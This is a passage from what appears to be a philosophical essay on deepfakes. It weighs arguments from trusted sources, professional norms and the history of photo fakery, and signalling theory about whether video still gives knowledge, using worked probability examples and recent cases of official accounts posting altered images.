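Forgers can also take over the channels that people trust. In July 2020, hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent people to promote a bitcoin scam. Early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, hackers used a Ukrainian news website to publish a deepfake in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Harris discusses the Twitter case in *Video on demand* and replies that getting a fake into a trusted channel is much harder than making one, and that better security can make it harder still. This seems a good reply. The owners of a channel can also disown a fake, often quickly, though perhaps not quickly enough if it appears just before an election.

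It is less clear how the argument applies when the channel is secure but the journalists themselves can't tell whether a video is real. Rini imagines a politician who joins a television news programme by video call and says something offensive. The politician's staff then insist that the caller was an actor using a real-time deepfake. The broadcaster is honest and has not been hacked, but by itself it can confirm only that it received the call.

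### When people trust the wrong sources

Harris grants that people often misplace their trust, and adds that those who trust a video's source may overlook obvious signs of manipulation, especially if they want to believe what the video shows.

Sorell gives an example from American politics that doesn't involve video. In early 2022, most Republicans reportedly still believed that large-scale fraud had compromised the 2020 presidential election, even though Republican election officials and judges appointed by Trump had looked into the claim and rejected it. So credible sources, even on their own side, weren't enough to convince them. Sorell finds some reassurance in people's habit of choosing news that favours their own party, because a deepfake that smears a politician they support will probably not reach them. But the same habit makes it easier for deepfakes that smear the other party's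 politicians to reach them.

Recordings used to help in disputes like these. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that people normally decide whether to believe something partly by how much they trust the person telling them, but that some evidence is strong enough to override this. For decades, she said, that evidence included video and audio. Nixon's defenders did not have to trust the newspapers to believe the tape. Harris's advice is hardest to follow in these disputes, where people needed a recording because they didn't trust each other's sources.

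Suppose two people see the bribery video on the same outlet. One thinks the outlet is as careful as in the example. The other thinks it would show anything that hurt the mayor, so he gives its endorsement no weight. Before deepfakes, the first should have been 98% confident that the bribe was real and the second about 50%. Afterwards, the first should be 83% confident and the second 9%. Deepfakes have widened their disagreement, even though both have reasoned correctly from their views of the outlet.

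Harris could reply that the second person's distrust is the real problem, and that he claimed only that well-placed trust would contain the threat. That is true, but it makes his conclusion more useful as advice than as a prediction. He says in *AI or Your Lying Eyes* that trust in institutions is in short supply.

### Witnesses without standing

The people with the most to lose are those whom others have no particular reason to trust. On 25 May 2020, the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for about nine minutes. The first police statement was titled "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction" and did not mention the kneeling. Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old on her way to a shop, had filmed the killing on her phone, and she posted the video on Facebook that night. The next day the police chief fired Chauvin and the three officers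 with him. At Chauvin's trial, as Carlson recounts, the prosecutor Jerry Blackwell told the jurors that they could believe their eyes, and they convicted Chauvin of murder.

Anyone who judged the two accounts only by the standing of their sources would have sided with the police. Frazier had no track record, and most viewers of her video had never heard of her. They believed it because of what it showed and because they didn't think a passer-by could have faked it, but deepfakes weaken the second reason.

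The bribery example gives some idea of the size of the loss. The outlet shows half of the genuine videos and leaves out the other 50. Before deepfakes, it also left out about 98 fakes, so a viewer who came across one of the omitted videos on a stranger's account could be about 34% confident that it was genuine. Now it leaves out about 980 fakes, and she should be about 5% confident. Her confidence in the videos that the outlet does show has fallen much less, from 98% to 83%. Trusted sources therefore protect only the people whose recordings they show.

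One reply is that journalists can vouch for a stranger's video after finding the person who made it, talking to other witnesses and looking for other recordings. This would have worked for Frazier's video, because other bystanders had filmed Floyd's death and the officers were wearing cameras. At the trial, Chauvin's lawyer disputed the cause of death, not the authenticity of the recordings.

But journalists need a reason to start investigating, and in Floyd's case Frazier's video gave them one. They also have limited time. In the example, an editor who investigated videos from strangers used to find that about one in two was genuine, but would now find that about one in 11 was. With the same staff, the outlet could not keep confirming half of the genuine videos, and it would probably first drop those from people with no contacts in the newsroom.

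## The argument from professional norms and the history of faked photographs

Habgood-Coote thinks deepfakes change less than pessimists expect because viewers who trust a careful broadcaster have always relied on many more people than those they could name. He attacks what he calls the "Epistemic Apocalypse narrative", which he finds in journalism, popular books and the work of philosophers such as Rini. According to this narrative, deepfakes will do terrible damage to the ways people gain and share knowledge, nothing like them has happened before, and the remedy is better technology. He replies that the first claim depends on a mistaken view of how recordings give knowledge, that fakes are nearly as old as photography, and that the problem is mainly social.

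### Relying on a practice

Rini thinks video helped photographs keep their credibility after Photoshop. The philosopher Dominic Lopes had offered a different explanation in his 2016 book *Four Arts of Photography*, in a passage that Habgood-Coote quotes. Lopes concludes that people still trust photographs because, among those who use them as evidence, "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished". He argues that the trust can't come from manipulation being hard, because it isn't, or from newsrooms and forensic laboratories insisting on film, because they have largely stopped using it.

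Sanford Goldberg's work on instruments helps to explain how a viewer could depend on a practice like this without knowing anyone in it. You can blame a neighbour who wrongly tells you that a bridge is shut, but it makes no sense to blame a thermometer for giving the wrong temperature. Goldberg defended treating the two cases differently in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*. He still does in *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), but adds that people who rely on instruments also depend on other people. People designed and made the thermometer, and our social practices entitle us to expect that they did so properly. This is "diffuse" reliance, which is reliance on a whole practice and its norms instead of on one person. Someone who thinks "if a war had broken out, I would have heard by now" relies on the news system in the same way,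 without trusting any particular reporter.

In a well-known example, someone looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually say that her belief about the time is justified but isn't knowledge. Goldberg thinks this depends on whether she is entitled to expect people to keep clocks running. If she is, somebody has failed to meet that expectation, and her belief may not even be justified. On this view, whether a belief is justified can depend on whether strangers have done their jobs, even if the believer has no way to tell.

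Habgood-Coote applies this to cameras. In *What the deep history of deepfakes tells us about trust in images* (2023), he lists some of the people on whom the viewer of a news photograph relies. The photographer has to get the light levels right, the designers of the camera and its software have to turn the light into an accurate image, the editor must not change anything important, and somebody has to write an honest caption. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

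1. Beliefs based on an instrument are justified if the people who design, operate and maintain it follow appropriate norms well enough.
2. Recordings come from instruments, and the relevant norms include those for editing and publishing them.
3. So recordings never gave knowledge that was independent of other people.
4. Passing off a deepfake as genuine breaks these norms, but people were already breaking them in other ways.
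5. So deepfakes bring a loss of degree, and video still gives the same kind of knowledge.

Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, replies that this misses what matters in Rini's argument. Even if every norm had lapsed in 2005, she says, video would still have been much harder to fake than photographs. She quotes a *Popular Science* article from that year that expressed concern about Photoshop but relief that no equivalent existed for films. So video had two protections, the norms and the difficulty of faking it, and deepfakes remove the second. Hyska also thinks that Lopes comes close to saying that only norms matter, which would imply that stick figures could be as good as photographs given the right professional norms.

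That consequence is less absurd than it sounds. Habgood-Coote points out that archaeologists' drawings of artefacts and ornithologists' drawings of birds can also come from well-regulated practices. But only a few trained people make those drawings, and they have little reason to lie. Hyska's main point seems right. Even if viewers have always depended on norms, that doesn't show how much of video's reliability came from norms and how much from the difficulty of faking it. If most of it came from the difficulty, deepfakes could make video much less reliable.

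### Fakes before computers

Habgood-Coote uses the history of photography to argue that recordings have survived widespread fakery before. Nineteenth-century negatives often left the sky blank, so photographers printed in a sky from another negative, sometimes using the same clouds in several pictures. Portrait studios hired artists to make customers look better in their portraits. The curator Mia Fineman finds in *Faking It* that nearly every kind of manipulation people associate with Photoshop existed before digital tools.

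In 1869 William Mumler stood trial on charges of fraud and larceny for selling "spirit photographs", in which dead relatives appeared behind the sitters. He made them by exposing the same picture more than once. Several experts testified against him, but he was acquitted. Some of his customers trusted their own judgement over the experts'. One man from Massachusetts insisted that the faint old woman behind him was his mother. After the trial, a columnist in the New York *World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The columnist imagined a forged picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's arms, and predicted that such forgeries would ruin reputations and confuse future historians. Habgood-Coote compares the column with a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, in which Franklin Foer predicted that manipulated video would destroy faith in our "strongest remaining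 tether" to a common reality.

In 1871, after the French army had crushed the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had briefly run the city, Eugène Appert made a series of political fakes showing its supposed crimes. He photographed the real streets, posed actors as the killers and victims, replaced the actors' heads with those of actual Communards, and painted in smoke and blood. He added names and dates, and one caption gives the time of a massacre as half past four. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. Habgood-Coote says in the longer paper that it isn't clear whether people took them to be genuine, although in the Cardiff University essay he says they seem to have convinced much of the French public. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged scenes, which supports the *World* columnist's worry about historians.

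Film-makers also faked footage of the Spanish-American War of 1898, staging cavalry charges and using toy boats to represent naval battles. In the 1920s, the New York *Evening Graphic* became notorious for "composographs", collages of actors and stock photographs that it printed as scenes from current scandals. One from January 1927 illustrated the troubled marriage of "Peaches" and "Daddy" Browning. Many showed women in sexualised poses, and readers called the paper the *Porno-Graphic*. Habgood-Coote regards composographs as a precedent for deepfake pornography, and Appert's montages as a precedent for political deepfakes.

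Until the 1880s, newspapers could not print photographs directly, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Newspapers continued to retouch photographs after half-tone printing made direct reproduction possible. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that "all photographs are altered to a greater or lesser degree" before they appear in a newspaper. Yet by the mid-twentieth century, press photographers regarded manipulation as a disgrace.

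Tucher (2017), in *I believe in faking*, explains how this happened in the United States. In the mid-1880s, reporters borrowed the word "fake" from the theatre and the underworld and used it cheerfully for harmless embellishment. In 1887, a trade journal suggested improving a story about a professor's indiscretion by turning the "washed-out blonde" of 23 into a charming brunette of 16. By the late 1890s, reporters who saw themselves as professionals had turned the word into an insult. Photographers adopted it just as reporters were giving it up. In 1902, Morris Burke Parkinson reportedly delighted the audience at the Photographers' Association of America by declaring that he believed in faking.

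News photographers, who were trying to establish a new profession at the time, had a good reason to disagree. They had to go and find a rhinoceros that an artist could draw at home, so an untouched photograph was evidence of the photographer's courage as well as the picture's accuracy. They built their reputation partly by denouncing fakers. Trade journals exposed a newspaper that had printed a picture of the wrong burning city, and another picture in which a woman had posed as a hanged suicide for ten dollars. But they mostly ignored the small improvements to snow and sky that nearly everyone made.

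### The dilemma

A pessimist might accept that viewers rely on a practice, and argue that deepfakes break its norms so badly that nobody can gain knowledge from it any more. Habgood-Coote answers with a dilemma. If large-scale fakery destroys the knowledge we get from recordings, past fakery must have destroyed it too, and the pessimist is committed to a general scepticism about recordings. If it doesn't, deepfakes needn't destroy that knowledge either.

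The pessimist could reply that past fakery did destroy knowledge, but only in some cases. Perhaps a buyer of Appert's prints in 1871 learned almost nothing from them about the Commune, while a reader of a good newspaper in 1975 learned a great deal from its photographs. This reply doesn't imply general scepticism about photographs, and Habgood-Coote himself says only that manipulation was widespread, and "perhaps prevalent in some periods and genres".

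It also matters what the fakers changed. If an engraver darkens the sky over a train wreck, readers can still learn that the train crashed and roughly how bad it was. Horgan's remark covers alterations of this kind as well as Appert's, and Habgood-Coote accepts that some of them were presumably innocuous. Fakers could therefore have altered nearly every picture and still misled people about very little. Deceptive deepfakes, by contrast, change the main thing a viewer wants to know.

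Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Habgood-Coote cites the editor of a photography magazine who wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'", but in Tucher's account the editor was defending photographers in general, many of whom made portraits or art. Parkinson's speech was about pleasing customers. Habgood-Coote also says press photographers called faking "an almost universal practice", but Tucher's article attributes the phrase to the 1887 trade journal, which was discussing written reporting.

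A further problem with the comparison to the 1890s is that, according to Tucher, photographs were "nearly invisible" in the mass press through the 1880s and 1890s. Many readers and editors preferred drawings, and readers did not expect everything in a newspaper to be literally true. The Cardiff essay calls the illustrated newspapers of this period perhaps the best historical model for the pessimists' nightmare, and observes that the nightmare didn't follow. But that may be because people did not yet rely on news photographs as they did later. If so, the period shows that a society can develop reliable photojournalism after a time of loose standards, but not what happens when a society that already depends on recordings can no longer trust them.

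One piece of Tucher's evidence does support Habgood-Coote's argument. In 1899 a former president of the Photographers' Association said that the public regarded the camera's work as "the embodiment of the truth". He had an interest in saying so, but if he was even partly right, decades of retouching and trick photographs had not made people cynical about photographs.

So the dilemma works well against anyone who thinks that recordings must stop providing knowledge as soon as convincing fakes exist. It is much weaker against Fallis, who can accept that photographs carried less information in some decades than in others.

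The failure of the 1869 prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems. The columnist's alarm looks silly now partly because photographers later developed norms that kept fakes out of respectable newspapers. That took about 40 years, and the *Evening Graphic* was still printing composographs well after that, so people in 1869 had reason to worry about the next few decades. If norms for deepfakes take as long, counting from 2017, they will be in place in the late 2050s.

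### Who follows the norms

Press norms constrain people who have a career to lose, but someone who uploads a clip from a new account has no editor and no professional reputation. Passing off a fake as genuine also breaks ordinary norms against lying, but people can punish only someone they can identify.

Even within the profession, enforcement is difficult. The World Press Photo contest disqualified 20% of its finalists in 2015, mostly for unacceptable digital processing. It then published a detailed code of ethics, but Tucher reports that 16% were still disqualified the following year. These figures show that the organisers took the norm seriously and could catch people who broke it, but also that many leading photographers broke it, or at least disagreed about what it allowed. Financially troubled newspapers have also been replacing staff photographers with members of the public with smartphones,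 so the norm covers a smaller share of the pictures that people see.

Rini replies, and Hyska agrees, that a norm deters cheats only in proportion to the chance of catching them. Once someone can also fake the video that might have exposed a faked photograph, breaking the norm is safer, even if the norm still formally exists. The argument from signalling theory also depends on catching and punishing cheats.

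Goldberg and Habgood-Coote also don't explain how much norm-breaking a practice can tolerate. Habgood-Coote admits that Goldberg has no account of partial compliance, and suggests that beliefs can still get important justification from a practice in which the violations are not "catastrophic". This is plausible, but pessimists claim that the violations involving deepfakes are catastrophic. Without a threshold, both sides can accept the theory and still disagree about whether deepfakes threaten knowledge.

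How well people comply with the norms also depends on which practice the viewer is relying on. Suppose one press photograph in 1,000 is deceptive, one in five clips on a viewer's phone is deceptive, and she sees ten clips for every press photograph. About 18% of everything she sees is then deceptive. Compliance is excellent if she is relying on press photography, but poor if she is relying on recordings in general. Goldberg's paper suggests that she should draw this distinction. He compares our knowledge of practices with our knowledge of speakers: we know that people giving directions are usually reliable and that used-car salespeople often aren't. A viewer who knows how social media works should therefore expect less of a clip she sees there. This seems right, but it brings Habgood-Coote's argument close to Harris's advice about sources, and it leaves the stranger with a genuine video in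 the same difficulty as before.

Fakes can also now be made in much larger numbers. Appert had to hire actors, photograph streets and paint each picture by hand. A retoucher who finished three composites a day would need most of a year to make 1,000, while one person with an image generator can make that many in an afternoon. Hyska emphasises that the new tools also take very little skill to use.

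In 2023 Habgood-Coote answered such worries by pointing out that convincing deepfakes needed large sets of images, a lot of computing power and often a skilled impersonator, and that the 2022 deepfakes of Zelenskyy and Putin were laughably bad. This was a reasonable description of the technology at the time, but it is now out of date. Huamani's *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (2026) describes a stream of AI videos of invented confrontations with American immigration officers, many of them probably posted just to get clicks. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks such videos for a living, told Huamani he thinks most viewers can't tell they are fake.

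### Governments and parties that publish fakes

Anonymous accounts were always likely to ignore professional norms, but it is a bigger problem for Habgood-Coote's argument if institutions that people expect to be accurate ignore them too.

On 22 January 2026, the account of the US Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had taken part in a protest at a Minnesota church. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* describes her expression as neutral. The White House then posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Armstrong was distressed and crying. According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the second picture was highly realistic and had no watermark or label. Fortune (2026) reported that Armstrong released her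 own video of the arrest the next day. Officials did not apologise, and the deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote that the "memes will continue".

In September 2026, President Trump posted a picture of himself greeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reported that both first ladies seemed to have vanished from it, leaving only Trump's aide Natalie Harp in the background. In the Danish newspaper article *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, Madsen (2026) compared the picture with a photograph by the news agency AFP and found several details that didn't match. The same month, the Russian embassy in South Africa shared an AI-generated selfie of Vladimir Putin with other leaders of the BRICS group of countries. Euronews' *Politicians' AI-use on the rise as Russia shares fake Putin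 selfie* (2026) treats the post as part of a growing trend among public figures and institutions.

Political parties also publish AI-generated content. ZeMKI's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026), from a media research centre in Bremen, discusses provocative AI-generated posts by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The researcher Stephanie Geise says that far-right parties have fewer qualms about ethically questionable methods, and that the AfD benefits because other parties play fair. In the United States, outside groups make some of this content. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, reports on AI-generated advertisements that a conservative nonprofit made to attack a Texas Senate candidate.

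These cases don't show that press photographers have become less honest. The press norm worked well in some of them, since the AFP photograph was useful only because people could rely on the agency not to have altered it. The cases don't establish a trend in government either, because journalists picked them for being striking, and governments used faked photographs as propaganda throughout the twentieth century. But people now get pictures directly from official accounts, with no editor in between, and the White House case suggests that an official publisher can admit to a realistic fake and face few consequences.

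The defence that officials gave resembles the one that photographers gave around 1900. Parkinson said that faking could reach "not literal, but spiritual and eternal truth". David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, told Huamani that calling the Armstrong picture a meme looked like an attempt to present it as a joke and so escape criticism for posting manipulated media. Both groups claimed that the norm against deception didn't apply to their kind of picture, without rejecting the norm itself. The Republican consultant Zach Henry said that people who spend their lives online would recognise the meme at once, but that grandparents might not, because it looks real. So some viewers will take the same picture as a joke and others as a record of an arrest.

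Politicians, however, have different incentives from the news photographers of around 1900, who gained by rejecting fakes because newspapers wanted pictures that readers would accept as fact. A politician's supporters may enjoy a fake that humiliates an opponent, and rivals who refuse to make one may lose attention. If Geise is right about the AfD, restraint puts the parties that practise it at a disadvantage. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA also worries that official fakes give others in positions of power permission to share unlabelled ones. A norm against fakes could still develop in politics, but Tucher's history gives little reason to expect it to develop by the same route.

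### A social problem

Habgood-Coote could accept nearly all of this, since he told the American radio programme Marketplace (2023) that the problems could still be serious. He thinks we should ask how to design good norms for making and sharing recordings, rather than whether deepfakes are bad.

The official cases support him on this point. Nobody needed detection software to discover that the White House had altered the photograph, because the original was already public. Officials admitted altering it, and better software would not have made them care. Habgood-Coote uses the term "technochauvinism" for the tendency to treat social problems as technical ones and forget the people who design and run the machines. He also gives an example of an inaccurate practice that involved no faking. Until the 1980s, manufacturers calibrated colour film for white skin, and photographs often hid the faces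 of people with dark skin in shadow.

But a social problem can be as large as a technical one, and harder to solve. Technology also contributed to the solution he admires. Tucher credits smaller cameras, faster shutters and better printing, as well as professional pride, with making photojournalism possible. Hyska thinks his call for better norms is compatible with her own argument, provided we first understand what the new tools have changed.

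Some of his proposals have held up better than others. He suggests banning deepfake forums from mainstream sites, removing the money from deepfake pornography and taking down open-source tools, so that fewer people know how to make convincing fakes. Taking down the tools made more sense when making a convincing fake took practice. Now the software supplies most of the skill, and it is difficult to take down once many people have copies. Platforms can still remove particular fakes, though not necessarily because they are fake. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said Facebook should remove a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees.

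He also hopes that people outside any profession can enforce norms. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Twitter users adopted to expose accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. The example is encouraging, although it concerned false identities, not false recordings.

Finally, Habgood-Coote suggests making "deepfake" a term of abuse, as news photographers did with "faker". The word already carries some of that meaning, but people can also use it against honest work. After Paul Hansen's picture of a funeral in Gaza won the World Press Photo contest in 2013, the website ExtremeTech ran an article claiming he had "faked" it with Photoshop. Critics were arguing about whether he had processed the picture too heavily, and the site later softened its headline to a question.

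## The argument from signalling theory

Press norms restrain only people who have something to lose by breaking them. The philosophers Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga think the technology also protects recordings, because recording a real scene with a camera is easier than inventing one. Their paper, *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, borrows a model from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long asked why animals that could gain by deceiving each other are so often honest. They agree with Fallis that deepfakes lower a video's likelihood ratio, but mimics do the same to other animals' signals, and most of those signals still work.

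### What keeps signals honest

In this model, a signal is a feature or behaviour that selection has shaped to convey information. A bird's bright colours are a signal because they evolved to show potential mates that it is healthy. Veins that bulge when someone is angry are not a signal, although an onlooker can learn from them, because they did not evolve to express anger. The selection can also be cultural. Eighteenth-century artists and scientists copied the images that a camera obscura, a darkened box with a lens, projected from the scene in front of it. People then wanted cameras that were accurate and easy for amateurs to use, and automating the process helped with both. So Atencia-Linares and Artiga class photographs as signals of how real things look.

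Signals sometimes mislead. A vervet monkey may mistakenly give its eagle alarm when it sees a plane. Harmless milk snakes deceive predators with bands like a coral snake's. If milk snakes became too common, predators would do better to ignore the bands. According to the model, four mechanisms usually keep this from happening.

The simplest thing that keeps signals honest is common interest. Nestlings' begging is mostly honest because parents and chicks both benefit when hungry chicks get food. Similarly, people who take pictures for a family album want them to look like the family, and an Airbnb host and guest usually both want accurate pictures of the room. Opponents' interests overlap much less. In the model games of *Communication and Common Interest*, informative signals become more likely as the interests of sender and receiver converge, though they occasionally survive without any common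 interest.

Biologists call a signal an index when the sender's body makes it hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders competing for a web, for example, vibrate it in a way that depends on their weight, and a spider gives up without a fight if its rival is at least 10% heavier. A light spider can't imitate a heavy one's vibrations, although it can win if a scientist adds a weight to its back. Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare this to daguerreotypes and Polaroids, which leave no negative for a forger to combine with another. They also compare it to largely automatic cameras, which leave the photographer less room to interfere.

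Their argument depends mainly on the cost of signals. In the standard example, a peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes the bird easier to catch, so only a strong male can grow a splendid one and survive. In photography, a convincing false picture has usually taken more skill, equipment and time than a true one. The artist Jerry Uelsmann used up to twelve enlargers to make his pictures of impossible scenes. A child can take a photograph with a phone, but making a convincing composite in Photoshop takes practice and is always an extra step.

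Biologists disagree about whether cost itself keeps signals honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that signals can stay honest even when an honest signal costs its sender nothing or benefits it, as long as a dishonest one costs the sender more than it brings in. Atencia-Linares and Artiga allow for this. They mention carotenoids, pigments that turn many animals yellow or red but also support the immune system, so that a sickly animal gives up more by using them for colour than a healthy one does. This version of the theory suits photography better, since a snapshot is nearly free, but it makes the cost mechanism depend on the difference in cost between a true picture and a false one.

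Finally, animals punish cheats. Rhesus monkeys harass companions that find food and fail to call. Newspapers and scientific journals also punish people who manipulate pictures, and in 2021 Twitter users criticised the model Kendall Jenner for posting an obviously altered picture of herself.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that each of their four mechanisms covers only some pictures, but they think that together the mechanisms keep accurate pictures much more common than fakes. They contrast their view with Harris's, which relies on social practices such as checking sources. Only one of their mechanisms, punishment, works mainly through social practices. This has the advantage that accurate pictures would still be more common even where nobody enforces norms, but a change in the technology can remove this protection.

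### How hard it is to make a fake now

In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that making a convincing deepfake was "far from easy". The software was generally free, but the forger also needed a graphics processor, skill in editing pictures and dubbing sound, a lot of time, and plenty of high-quality footage of two people who looked fairly alike.

This was true then and for a while afterwards. Hyska (2025) could still describe videos that AI made from text as "more funny than convincingly videographic". But in May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which produced short clips with matching speech and sound effects from text. OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in September. OpenAI charged developers as little as ten cents per second of video, so a 12-second clip could cost $1.20, and it took minutes to make. According to *Signing Right Away* (2025), simple text prompts now do what once took specialised skill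 and a lot of computing power. On 1 January 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that people could no longer assume that what they see is real, according to Fakewhale's *After Evidence* (2026).

Few of the obstacles on the 2022 list remain. The company's servers replace the graphics processor, and the model does the editing and dubbing. A forger who invents the people in a clip needs no footage. To imitate a particular person, the forger still needs pictures and a voice sample, but *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) points out that interviews and livestreams supply these for anyone in public life. It also describes the tools as commodities and says that generating a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating a recording.

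The clips are still short, and a forger may have to try several times to get one without an obvious mistake. Faking an hour-long interview would be much more work than faking a bribe. But most things that ruin reputations, including bribes, can be shown in a few seconds.

The companies have also added safeguards. Sora 2 put a visible watermark on its videos and was meant to refuse requests to show living people without their consent. Within days, websites were offering to remove the watermark. Such safeguards probably stop many casual forgers, but they matter less to a determined one, who can choose the least protected tool that is good enough. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released several of its Wan video models for anyone to download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't need any company's permission.

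Indices have weakened as well. Until recently, the best equivalent of the spider's weight in a video was the body of the person shown. Detection software looked for natural blinking, a steady gaze, and the faint changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat, on the assumption that forgers couldn't reproduce them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reports that high-resolution generators can now imitate all three. A Polaroid is still hard to alter, but this doesn't help much because someone can take a Polaroid of a fake on a screen.

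The cost advantage of true pictures over false ones was also never as large as Atencia-Linares and Artiga suggest. They compare a fake with an ordinary photograph of something already in front of the camera, but for many of the recordings that people care about most, the difficult part is being there to capture the event. Hyska describes how Eadweard Muybridge needed better emulsions, faster shutters and trip wires to photograph a galloping horse in 1877. Ambra Battilana Gutierrez had to meet Harvey Weinstein again to record him secretly. A genuine video of the mayor taking a bribe can be made only if somebody is filming when it happens. A fake now costs a dollar or two, so fake recordings of secret or rare events have become cheaper to make than genuine ones.

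Low costs also bring in forgers who don't care much about the subject. Suppose a false clip earns whoever posts it an average of $5 in advertising. If a clip costs $500 to make, nobody will make one for the money, but if it costs $1.20, people will make thousands.

That leaves common interest and punishment, which do help keep signals honest. Common interest probably explains why most of the pictures that friends send each other are still accurate. But punishment depends on finding the forger and on other people objecting to the forgery. This is Habgood-Coote's argument again, and it has the same difficulty with anonymous accounts. The part of the argument that relied on the technology has lost most of its force, at least for short videos, and its defenders had acknowledged that this could happen.

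### When it pays to trust anyway

Atencia-Linares and Artiga's second argument doesn't require fakes to be rare. They distinguish two senses in which a signal can be reliable. In the narrow sense, which they attribute to Fallis, a video is a reliable sign of an event if its likelihood ratio is above 1. In the broad sense, a signal is reliable if receivers do better on average by believing it than by ignoring it.

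They explain the broad sense with flowers. Some flowers look as if they contain pollen but don't. An insect that visits one wastes a short flight, while an insect that stops visiting flowers that look like this misses its food, so it may do better to keep visiting even if most of them are fake. If the fake flowers eat insects, visiting may be a mistake even if only a few are fake.

Deepfakes could therefore multiply in several ways. The four mechanisms might limit their numbers enough that accurate images still dominate. Or there might be a great many fakes that do little harm, such as videos of cats in funny situations. Videos would carry less information in both cases, as Fallis says, but Atencia-Linares and Artiga see a serious threat only if fakes become both common and harmful to those who believe them. They say Fallis needs to argue that this will happen.

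They don't give a formula, but the idea is easy to put into one. Let p be the share of images that are accurate, B the benefit of believing an accurate one, and C the cost of believing a fake, both compared with ignoring the image. Trusting pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than C / (B + C). If B is 9 and C is 1, trusting pays as long as more than 10% of the images are accurate. If B is 1 and C is 9, it pays only if more than 90% are. "Accurate" here has to mean accurate about whatever the viewer wants to know, because an image can be partly real and partly generated. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a photographed scene can contain a generated object, and that a real performance can come with synthetic speech.

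The formula also gives the pessimists some support. Suppose that 85% of videos accusing politicians of crimes are genuine, and that B is 1 and C is 9. A viewer who believes 100 of them gains 85 and loses 135. She would do better to ignore them all, even though she would miss 85 real crimes. Videos can therefore stop being reliable in the broad sense while most of them are still accurate.

In the bribery example there were 100 genuine videos and 99 misleading ones before deepfakes, so trusting a video was worthwhile if B was about as large as C. With 990 misleading videos, p falls to about 9%, and trust is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a corrupt mayor is about ten times the harm of wrongly condemning an honest one. Most legal systems assume nearly the reverse, that condemning an innocent person is much worse than failing to catch a guilty one.

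The result also depends on which images one counts together. Suppose a viewer sees 900 harmless clips, all accurate, and 100 accusations, of which 90 are fake, with B at 1 and C at 9 as before. If she believes everything, she gains 910 and loses 810, so she is 100 better off than if she had believed nothing. Believing only the harmless clips would have left her 900 better off. So even if trusting all videos is better than trusting none, it can be a bad mistake to trust the kind that pessimists worry about. Harris makes a related point in favour of the optimists, that the huge number of pornographic deepfakes doesn't undermine what a viewer can learn from a video of a politician's speech. By the same reasoning, though, large numbers of honest holiday videos don't make the bribery video more trustworthy.

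The comparison with animals has a further weakness. An insect that lands on the wrong flower is itself harmed, so if fakes do enough harm, insects will stop responding. A voter who believes a false video of a politician usually loses very little, because the harm falls mostly on the politician and on everyone who has to live with the election result. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) mentions AI-generated group portraits that linked Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Someone who believed those pictures and passed them on lost almost nothing. Trusting such images could remain worthwhile for viewers long after it had become bad for their city. Financial fakes are more like the carnivorous flower. In May 2023 a verified account spread an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and American share prices dipped briefly, so anyone who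 sold in a hurry probably regretted it.

### Whether a policy that pays gives knowledge

Suppose B is 9 and C is 1, and only 20 images in every 100 are accurate. A viewer who believes all of them gains 180 and loses 80, so she is much better off trusting them. But 80 of her 100 beliefs are false, and it would be odd to say that she knows the other 20 things. The images are reliable for her only in the sense that a very sensitive smoke alarm is reliable. It makes sense to leave the building whenever the alarm goes off, but hearing it isn't enough for her to know that there is a fire.

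Coral snakes are a real example. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, mapped the ranges of more than 1,000 snake species using museum records and published sources. In any given place, they found two to six times as many mimic species as coral snake species. Individual mimics also outnumbered coral snakes in 70% of the map squares where coral snakes live. They cite an experiment with starlings and bitter mealworms in which mimics still gained some protection when they outnumbered the bitter mealworms nine to one. Predators still avoid red and black bands, presumably because a coral snake can kill them and they can usually find other prey.

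This fits the broad sense of reliability well, because the signal is still useful even though most of the snakes that carry it are harmless. It doesn't fit Atencia-Linares and Artiga's claim that mimics can't be too frequent. The signal is also little help to anyone who wants to know which snakes are venomous. Fallis's conclusion was about how good videos are as evidence, so even if people should go on acting on videos, that doesn't answer him.

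The narrow sense is closer to what Fallis had in mind, but it sets a very low bar. A video with a ratio of 1.1 would count as reliable, even though it would be nearly useless, raising a 1% chance that the mayor took a bribe to only about 1.1%.

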